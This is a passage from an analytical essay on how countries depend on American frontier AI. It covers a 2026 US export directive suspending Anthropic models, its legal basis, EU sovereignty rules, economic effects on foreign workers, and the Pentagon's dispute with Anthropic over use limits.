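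Anthropic denied that the safeguards had failed broadly. It said that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that the evidence it had seen showed a narrow bypass that turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. The company argued that no developer could release a new frontier model under the government's standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

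The company was defending its own product with its own tests, but the government gave the public little to weigh against them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that in the first days the government had disclosed neither the order nor its reasons. The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

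Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied. A home state can therefore deny access without an order, and a foreigner who could not get GPT-5.6 in June had no directive to challenge.

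### Whether an answer is an export

Under American law, a company can export something without sending it abroad. If it shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign person on American soil, the law counts this as an export to the country that person comes from, known as a deemed export. An engineering firm in Ohio may need a licence to show certain drawings to an Iranian employee. A foreign person, for this purpose, is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so the rule covers a French engineer on a work visa but not one with a green card.

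Lutnick's letter treated the use of a model as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call this a release of technology. The government might reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay responds that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable form, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that form with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

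According to Mayer Brown, BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, the difficulty arose because lawmakers had written the rules for single transfers between two parties, and officials were now applying them to a service anyone could use at any time.

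The letter was also oddly broad. It relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but its licence requirement also covered a dentist in Toronto. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face, at least for answers that would help someone build cyber weapons.

### What standing foreigners had

Most foreigners were in the same position in June as the farmers in Goodin's example. The letter bound Anthropic, but the dentist in Toronto could not have broken it, so the all-subjected principle gives her no claim to a say. The November chip rule is different because the owner of a Malaysian data centre can break it.

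However, the grain policy wasn't aimed at the farmers, whereas the directive deliberately excluded foreigners by nationality. Some of these foreigners also lived under American law. An Indian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office pays American taxes and must obey American police, yet for two weeks the directive barred her from a model she may have helped to build. Even the all-subjected principle gives her a strong claim to a hearing.

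The directive was less coercive than a conditional threat because it required nothing of foreigners. But this also left them with no way to comply. No promise from the French government would have met Lutnick's conditions, which were all for Anthropic to meet.

Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, and it negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The dentist would have found it harder to challenge the decision. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions like this one from the statute under which people usually challenge federal agencies, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court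 little to decide and the legal question unresolved.

### Americans lost access too

Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone, so a lawyer in Chicago had as much reason as the dentist in Toronto to want it back, and the lawyer could phone her congressman. Rozenshtein observed in the first days that the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry. So for about eighteen days, foreigners had powerful allies whom the order did not target.

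That alliance was weakest where the government could tell the two groups apart. Mythos 5 had relatively few users, all organisations that Anthropic knew by name. When the government began to make exceptions, American organisations got the model back while foreign ones waited.

Better identity checks would probably do the same to users of Fable 5, though this is an untested inference. Banks check passports, and AI providers could too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, already advises companies to consider controls based on users' nationality. A provider with such controls could have carried out the directive as written, and the lawyer in Chicago might never have noticed. Even without such controls, providers could quickly obey an order limited to people outside the United States, because they already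 refuse service in some countries based on the user's location. Americans lost Fable 5 in June partly because the government's directive also covered foreigners living in the United States.

Social platforms gave foreigners better protection against being cut off, because users at home would have lost something too. If the United States had ordered Facebook to drop every user in the Philippines, Americans with relatives in Manila would have lost touch with them on the platform. An American who uses Claude loses nothing directly when a Filipino can no longer use it. Weak network effects make an AI provider easy to leave, but they also mean that the remaining users lose less when the provider cuts others off.

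Some of the shared interest would remain even with identity checks. Anthropic would still lose foreign revenue, and an American company with an office in Toronto would still have trouble running different models in different places. Checks might also help some foreigners, since an official who can tell a Canadian dentist from a Russian intelligence officer has less reason to exclude both.

### Reactions in Évian and Brussels

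G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June, three days after the shutdown began. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

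Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi shared the worry, saying that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure, according to Clubic. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was milder. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and said both sides would benefit if Europe used the best ones.

The leaders discussed a scheme under which countries or companies could become "trusted partners" and use the restricted models, but the summit ended without an agreement. Such a scheme might have helped France and India, but it would have done little for a clinic in Vietnam. Macron said that democracies ultimately want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes, and Modi also made his case on behalf of democracies. Both wanted access for their own countries, and neither seems to have objected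 to Washington deciding which countries get it.

The European Commission had proposed a partial answer on 3 June, nine days before the directive. Its draft Cloud and AI Development Act sorts cloud services for public bodies into four levels of sovereignty. The first requires data to stay in European data centres. The second requires that no state outside the EU be able to switch the service off remotely. The third requires headquarters and control in the EU, and staff with European nationality. The fourth, which the Commission intends for defence, requires European control of everything from hardware to software. The Commission expects 70% of government data to need only the first level, so the protection against remote shutdown would cover the other 30%.

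This may not give much protection. A senior EU official has said that Amazon and Google could meet the second level, although both must obey American orders. The June directive also bound Anthropic rather than the cloud companies, so customers who used its models through the big cloud platforms lost them too, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. Even a data centre in Frankfurt that nobody abroad could switch off would not, on its own, have kept Fable 5 available there on 12 June.

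Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, objects that the Commission would put police, courts and border guards at the second level. She calls this "institutionalised dependence". The Council and the Parliament are still working out their positions and may change the levels.

### How much a short cutoff proves

Some writers think that Europe overreacted. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, allows that the directive may have been misguided or disproportionate, but rejects the idea that it was a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, describes the directive as a knee-jerk response with the only tool available. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling.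 The directive still did damage, and another analysis from CEPA, the think tank that published Reiners, lists harm to cyber defenders, anger in Europe and gains for Chinese competitors.

They are probably right about intentions, since the stated conditions included nothing that the United States wanted from France or Canada. But domination, in Pettit's sense, depends on impunity, not on bad intentions. The best version of the reply is therefore that the United States can cut foreigners off, but it hurts itself when it does and soon has to stop.

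In a future suspension, identity checks could spare American customers, whose losses were part of the pressure to end this one. Anthropic and the US government negotiated its end between themselves, and it is hard to tell whether foreign complaints made any difference. The models were also very new. Fable 5 was three days old on 12 June, so few customers can have built much around it. Losing a model that hospitals had relied on for three years would do far more damage, though the provider would also lose more revenue.

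To the objection that June was an aberration, Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown they can use it. They point to a new process in which the government reviews frontier models before release. The later evidence is mixed. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls, but its November chip rule dropped the Biden-era controls on model weights. One suspension is not enough to tell how often the United States will do this, but the government has shown that it can do it between a Friday afternoon and that night.

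### Guaranteed access

Reiners wants the United States to promise its allies continued access, partly because fear of a cutoff makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive to Europeans. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, has already asked for such a guarantee. It was his main request when he went to Washington to sign the EU up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, but he did not get even an informal one.

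Woodward and Rogoyski suggest modelling a guarantee on agreements that secure energy and defence supplies. It could include published criteria for restricting access, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy for those cut off. They also want providers to build ways to serve allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when general access stops.

With published criteria, customers in June would have known what kind of flaw could lose them access to the model. Consultation would have been harder if officials really believed that a weapon was loose, but they could at least have telephoned the British and French governments. Exempting allies would have required Anthropic to identify which users qualified, using the same identity checks that would let a government spare only Americans. Compensation would make a mistaken cutoff more expensive.

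Reform inside the United States could help foreigners even if it promised them nothing. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies. If officials could order a fix narrower than a shutdown, foreign users might keep their access simply because American users kept theirs.

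A formal guarantee would probably have an exception for national security, which was the reason the government gave in June. International trade law has the same problem, because it lets a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests. In 2022, World Trade Organization panels found that this exception did not justify American tariffs on steel and aluminium, but the United States rejected the rulings and said it would keep the tariffs.

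A guarantee may also require concessions. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for an agreement with the United States on a vast AI campus. Other countries might face similar terms.

A host state would be safer with a copy of the model than with a promise. A provider could license a closed model to run on servers that the host state controls. The home state could not then switch it off from abroad, just as it could not switch off an open-weight model. But the home state could use export law to forbid the deal beforehand. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest case of something that export law covers. The provider would also have to trust a foreign government to guard the weights, its most valuable secret.

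## AI as an input to a country's economy

Foreign AI can change a country's economy even if nobody cuts off access to it. A social platform is mainly a medium that carries what people say to one another and sells advertising space beside it. An input, such as electricity, steel or an accountant's time, is something firms use to make other things. A model that drafts contracts or checks insurance claims is an input because it does work a firm would otherwise pay someone to do.

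Social platforms are also economic inputs, to a limited extent. A bakery in Manila that advertises on Facebook uses it to sell bread. But a platform can't earn more from advertising than advertisers will spend, which is roughly 1% of the world's income. AI providers compete for part of the wage bill, and wages are about half of national income in most rich countries. The record of platforms therefore probably understates how much money could go to foreign AI providers.

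Oil may be a better comparison. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, observe that people have promoted both oil and AI as the key to growth and national ambitions. They say the analogy fails in that oil companies had to buy access to a resource under someone else's land, whereas AI companies offer the resource themselves. Iran could nationalise its oil industry in 1951 because the wells could not be moved, but a government that seized an AI provider's local office would not gain control of the provider's models.

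Most countries will be more like oil importers, which can become poorer when prices rise even if their supply is never interrupted. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) said that imported fossil fuels had cost Europe an extra €90 billion since the start of the conflict that closed the Strait of Hormuz, "without a single molecule of energy added".

### How the losses arise

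Suppose a law firm in Lisbon stops employing a paralegal and pays an American AI provider instead. She would have spent most of her wages in Portugal, but the provider's fee goes abroad. Portugal also loses the income tax and social security contributions on her pay. The firm's profits rise, but most rich countries raise far more tax from work than from profits.

Workers who keep their jobs can also lose out. If a model could do most of a translator's work for a third of her salary, her employer can refuse her a raise without buying the model. Her pay then falls behind, but the country's trade statistics show no payment for AI.

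A country that exports services can lose income even if nobody there uses AI. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with an American AI model, the bank keeps the savings and the Philippines loses the whole contract. An article from the United Nations University argues that AI is shifting advantage in trade from labour to data, infrastructure and algorithms, which would prevent poor countries from growing the way they used to.

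### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A country has a national income of 100, of which wages are 55. Foreign AI replaces a fifth of wage work, for which firms had paid 11, at a third of the price. Firms now pay 3.67 abroad and save 7.33.

If the displaced workers find nothing else to do, wages fall to 44, other domestic income rises from 45 to 52.33, and national income falls to 96.33. The government taxes labour at 30% and firms' savings at 20%. It loses 3.30 from the first tax and gains 1.47 from the second, so its revenue falls by 1.83 while more people need support.

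If the displaced workers all find equal work, wages return to 55 while firms keep their savings. The same AI, bought at the same price from the same foreign company, then makes the country richer, raising national income to 107.33 and leaving the government 1.47 better off.

| Case | Change in national income | Change in tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI, displaced workers stay unemployed | −3.67 | −1.83 |
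| Foreign AI, displaced workers find equal work | +7.33 | +1.47 |
| Domestic AI, displaced workers stay unemployed | 0 | −1.10 |
| Export work lost to AI that foreign clients buy, workers stay unemployed | −11 | −3.30 |

The third row separates the effect of losing jobs from the effect of buying abroad. If the provider were domestic and paid 20% tax on its 3.67, the government would still be 1.10 short. So most of the government's loss in the first row comes from unemployment, and only 0.73 comes from the provider being foreign. But the loss of national income comes entirely from the payment abroad.

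If displaced workers recover only part of their old wages, national income can rise while tax revenue falls. National income breaks even once they earn a third of their old wages, but tax revenue does not break even until they earn about 56%. Between those two points, the country has enough extra income to compensate the people who lose out, but the government has to raise taxes to do it.

The example assumes that firms keep their savings as taxable profits. If competition makes them cut prices instead, the government collects less from profits but people can buy more with their incomes. If foreign shareholders own the firms, some of the 7.33 leaves the country too. The provider might also raise its price once firms have dismissed the people who used to do the work.

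### The permanent periphery

The gloomiest version of this future is a whole country falling behind for good. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, calls this the permanent periphery, by analogy with the "permanent underclass" that some people in San Francisco fear joining. His argument can be set out like this:

1. AI will keep improving, perhaps faster than it does now.
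2. American frontier developers will take most of the economic gains.
3. AI will come to dominate economic life and the contest between states.
4. Models a few months behind the best ones will often be a poor substitute for them.
5. American companies and officials will have reasons to serve trusted and American customers first.
6. The main protections against impoverishment, such as voters who can tax or restrain the developers, exist only inside the United States.
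7. So countries without frontier AI will suffer its disruption, miss many of its benefits and lose the power to change their position.

Leicht takes the first three premises for granted and asks what follows for everyone else.

To support premise 4, he argues that rivals of the leading companies can afford fewer and fewer of the chips they need to keep up. He also points to work where AIs compete directly, such as financial trading, in which no fixed level of ability is enough because the level needed depends on the opponent's AI. This second argument is convincing for a trading desk in Frankfurt but less so for a hospital that needs AI to write discharge letters.

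Some recent evidence supports premise 5. Providers worry about misuse, rivals copying their models and running short of computing capacity, and Leicht notes that all three worries give them a reason to favour customers at home. He writes that when Anthropic first offered a Mythos model to selected organisations in April, none of them was foreign, and by late May a few American firms had a two-month lead. But foreign organisations had access by June, so the lead was temporary, at least until the government intervened.

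Premise 6 is only partly right. Portuguese voters can't tax OpenAI's worldwide profits, but they can tax Portuguese firms that save money by using its models. In the worked example, those savings are twice the payment abroad. The premise is much stronger for the Philippines when an American bank closes its call centre there, because the savings, like the AI profits, are then in the United States.

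The conclusion is mostly about relative decline. Leicht accepts that people on the periphery would become richer and healthier, only more slowly than people at the centre. He thinks this would still be a serious loss, because their countries would have little to trade and no say over a world that others were transforming. The word "permanent" is harder to defend, because Leicht himself warns countries that no economic advantage lasts forever, and this presumably applies to the American lead too.

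Leicht opposes self-sufficiency as a remedy. He argues that if Italy kept out the best AI, Italian firms would have worse inputs and would struggle against foreign competitors. They would then need protection too, and so would the firms that bought from them. Taiwan and South Korea protected industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch up with. Leicht doubts that ageing European countries could do the same.

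Leicht would rather have countries host American data centres in return for access, and specialise in things an AI economy will need, such as chipmaking equipment or precision manufacturing. He also recommends Denmark's employment model, which makes dismissal easy but provides generous temporary benefits and retraining. This would help with the second row of the table by moving displaced workers into new jobs. Leicht admits that his plan means accepting deep technological dependence. In Pettit's terms, a country would accept more domination to avoid relative poverty. It would also find it harder to threaten to block the provider.

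### Adoption and jobs so far

European firms have taken up AI quickly, though estimates differ widely. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU wants key sectors to use made-in-Europe AI* reports that 13% of European companies used it in 2024. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* cites von der Leyen's figures for 2025, which are 37% of EU businesses and 66% of those in Finland. But Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, puts the EU share at about one in five in a report to the Commission. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2025, ranging from 42% in Denmark to 5% in Romania. The surveys probably count different firms or different uses.

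Most of that use is still fairly shallow. Companies mainly use AI for writing, marketing and administration, according to Snabe's report as described in Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China în inteligența*. The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026) reports that 70 to 80% of Europeans use American models. None of these figures shows how much firms pay for AI, how many jobs it replaces or who keeps the savings.

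Evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours, and found no measurable effect of chatbots on either. Denmark is a useful case because its workers depend largely on foreign models, but the data end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks.

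*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen behind that of people the same age in less exposed jobs. Older workers in the most exposed jobs had not fallen behind. This may be an early sign of displacement, but the data come from the country that makes the AI, so they cannot show what happens when the provider's income goes abroad.

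India and the Philippines have the most to lose from what the fourth row of the table describes. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned about $38 billion. India's technology industry, much of which serves foreign clients, employs more than five million. Both industries were still growing by these measures. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced about 12,000 job cuts, or 2% of its staff, but its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills rather than AI. Layoffs are also a poor early measure of AI's effect, because call centres lose many employees every year and could shrink by not replacing them.

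Building AI at home would do little for these workers. India has a national programme worth about $1.14 billion, which pays for computing capacity and models in Indian languages. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) finds that India is stronger in data, computing and adapting AI to local values than in control over models. But even an excellent Indian model would not require a bank in New York to keep its call centre in Bengaluru.

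### Gaining from AI that others build

The first argument for buying foreign AI comes from the second row of the table, where AI does not replace a worker. A clinic may be able to afford competent translation for the first time, and a small manufacturer may get software it could never have paid engineers to write. Even when AI does replace a worker, domestic firms get most of the gain in the example, 7.33 compared with 3.67 for the foreign provider.

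Prices have also fallen fast. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, using a model that matched GPT-3.5's score on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) in November 2022, and 7 cents by October 2024. If AI in the worked example cost a thirtieth of the wages it replaced instead of a third, payments abroad would be only 0.37. The government would still be 1.17 short if nobody found new work, so cheap AI does not solve the tax problem. A firm that always uses the newest model, or runs agents that use far more tokens, will save less than these prices suggest.

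Europe's ageing population makes unemployment less likely. The EU could lose around 30 million workers by 2050, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. If AI does the work of people who have retired, nobody loses a wage, though the retirees' pensions still need funding.

Von der Leyen made the optimistic case on 16 September 2026, when she said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to "draw the greatest value from it" (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, 2026). A year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. Now she compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented but people across Western Europe mastered, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She wanted AI in factories,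 hospitals and farms, and the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) describes these as areas where Europe has the data.

Snabe developed the same idea in a Financial Times interview, relayed by Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*, arguing that specialised industrial models cost less than frontier models and can use data that only European manufacturers have. He also chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which could benefit from such a policy, and the European Ombudsman is investigating complaints about conflicts of interest. These possible conflicts do not make a turbine maker's maintenance records less valuable. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe did not need to win the race to build the largest models but needed enough expertise in models and hardware to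 keep its advantage in using them.

Speaking beside Snabe on 30 November, von der Leyen sounded more worried. According to Yeni Şafak, she said that if Europe had to rely on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others". TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* reports that she mentioned the American restrictions in June and a Chinese proposal in October to restrict exports of model weights. Asked whether Europe was giving up on general-purpose frontier models, she replied that it was starting with the sectors that would benefit most and could widen its scope later.

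This was a change of emphasis more than a reversal. In September she had already said that Europe needed its own AI for national security, and in November she still thought its best chance to lead was in industrial use. But the two speeches treat foreign AI differently. A printer in Venice owned his press, and nobody in Mainz could stop it or raise the price of each page. Open-weight models are somewhat similar, but when a European factory rents a model through an API, the provider can cut off access or raise the price.

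Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, offer a formula for this choice. A government picks a level of openness O, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full participation in international AI. The benefits, g ln(1 + kO), grow more slowly as openness increases, while the harm from exposure, pO, grows steadily. If we leave out the model's weights for sovereignty and risk, the best level is where a little more openness adds as much benefit as harm, so gk/(1 + kO) = p and O = g/p − 1/k. If the harm from each unit of openness doubles, the best level falls by more than half. Von der Leyen stressed the benefits in September and the harm from exposure in November. The model's assumption that harm grows steadily is probably too simple, because dependence may do little harm until the last good alternative disappears.

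Leicht and the optimists agree that most countries will not build frontier AI and should use it widely. They disagree about premise 2, that the developers will take most of the gains. In the worked example, the split depends on the price of AI relative to the wages it replaces. If AI costs a third of those wages, buyers keep twice as much as the provider gets, but if it costs nearly as much as the wages, they keep almost nothing. Competition, partly from Chinese open-weight models, now holds the price down. If Beijing restricted exports of weights, a factory in Stuttgart would have fewer alternatives when its American provider raised the price.

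## Military force and cyber security

Facebook helped spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, but the army and local mobs did the killing. Platforms could remove a person's account or amplify other people's violence, but they had little direct power to harm anyone physically. The states that lead in AI have armies, and AI companies now sell to those armies.

### Four kinds of coercive advantage

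AI superiority can make a state's use of force more effective. American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war. Neither account explains what Claude did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed to Maduro's capture, since American forces captured Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1990 without it.

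A state may not need to fight if others believe its threats. A threat to bomb a port is less convincing when the attacker expects to lose forty pilots. If drones guided by AI could do the same job, the attacker would risk fewer pilots and the threat would be easier to believe. Secret cyber weapons are less useful for making threats, because an attacker who proves that it can break into a system helps the owner find the flaw and fix it.

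If the state can threaten people with impunity, it dominates them in Pettit's sense, even if it never threatens anyone. For example, a government that could shut down Indonesia's power grid without suffering for it dominates Indonesians even while the grid is running.

The state can also refuse to share its defences. If it stops another country from buying the best models for finding flaws in that country's software, the country is easier for others to attack, even though the state itself has attacked nobody.

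### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink falls somewhere between a social platform and a weapon. As Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. SpaceX delivered Starlink terminals within days, and the Ukrainian army used them to communicate and direct drones.

Later that year, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. He refused, saying SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. His caution may have been sensible, but it meant a businessman in another country had decided where Ukraine could fight.

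When Musk made his remark about the front line in March 2025, he added that he would never turn Starlink off. He may have meant it, but like the kindly master in Pettit's example, he still had the power to break his promise. The American government was another source of risk. Musk denied the reports of American leverage that The Cairo Review cites, but if they were true, Ukraine depended on both his goodwill and the American government's to keep Starlink.

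Ukraine would still have been worse off without Starlink, which helped protect it from Russia but left it more exposed to domination by its supplier. AI need not create quite the same dependence. Starlink had no close rival in 2022, whereas a country may be able to choose between AI suppliers or download a model and run it itself.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic barred the department from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Fortune (2026) reports that these limits were in both the contract and the safeguards Anthropic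 had built into the models.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to serve national defence. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Anthropic refused the terms on 26 February.

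The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide how the military uses AI. Fried makes the best case for the Pentagon in *Who Governs the Machine*. She argues that terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are vague, and that a supplier free to interpret them in a crisis would have a veto over elected leaders. A commander can hardly wait during an operation for a company's lawyers to decide whether a human is sufficiently involved.

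On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and the department then allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. The measures also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

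The government had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's record "slim". She struck down one designation on 27 August, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. One of her reasons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), was that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with a company it claimed to fear as a saboteur.

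Anthropic lost the other case, by two votes to one, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on 25 September. The statute in that case covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, whereas the one Lin had considered concerns what an "adversary" might do to it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two episodes persuaded the majority. At one agency, Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers, and in the other case Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

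On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation still stands, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

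The designation affects foreign companies too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that businesses working for the American government, inside or outside the United States, may have to report their use of Anthropic's products and stop using them on Pentagon work. A Danish firm that makes parts for American aircraft could therefore have to drop Claude because of a contract dispute it had no say in.

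National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, under the court's reasoning, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk merely because it might deny or limit something the government considers necessary. Macron had the same worry about American AI after the June directive. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a presidential memorandum from June 2026 directs American security agencies to use diverse suppliers, including open-source models, and to keep operational control. They give the same advice to countries that depend on the United States. But unlike the Pentagon, most other countries can't replace one domestic supplier with another.

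### Whom the surveillance limit protects

Amodei describes Anthropic's first limit as a limit on mass domestic surveillance, but the appeals court quoted it as a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans". The first wording covers a French student in Ohio, but the second may not because she isn't American, and neither covers her parents in Lyon.

Amodei's reasons for the limit concern democracy at home. He points out that American agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. In his view, this is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and thinks it vital for defending democracies against autocratic rivals.

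American law makes a similar distinction. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. In 2008 Congress allowed intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The United States has long maintained that its main treaty obligation to respect privacy does not apply to what it does abroad. President Biden's 2022 order required agencies to consider foreigners' privacy as well and created a way for people from approved countries to complain, but later presidents can revoke it.

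The distinction also has practical reasons. Intelligence agencies exist largely to watch foreign governments and armies, and they can't ask those countries' courts for warrants. A government also has more power over people at home, whom it can arrest and tax, and it might use what it learns about them to stay in office. Mass surveillance at home can therefore weaken people's control over their government.

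This explains why Americans need the limit, but it doesn't justify leaving foreigners without one. An American agency that reads a Pakistani man's messages can keep him off flights or, in a war, mark him as a target, and he never had any control over that government to lose. A limit could also allow tapping a general's phone, which most people would call ordinary espionage, but forbid compiling a file on everyone in Lahore. Amodei's statement does not make that distinction. Even if Anthropic wins in court, people in Lahore will have only the privacy from American agencies that American law already gives them.

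The limit on autonomous weapons applies regardless of the target's nationality, and it would probably help foreigners most, since American weapons are mostly for use abroad. But Amodei does not reject such weapons in principle. He says current models are too unreliable to run them and proper guardrails don't yet exist, and he offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable. The protection may therefore last only until those problems are solved.

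"Any lawful use" also has limits, because the law of armed conflict forbids American forces from targeting civilians of any nationality. That law does much less to protect civilians' privacy, especially in peacetime.

### AI in cyber attacks

AI has become much better at cyber attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it. No public model had finished the attack. A full attempt cost about £65, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. On the simulated network that AISI used to test Kimi K3 in July, the best closed models completed the attack more often than not.

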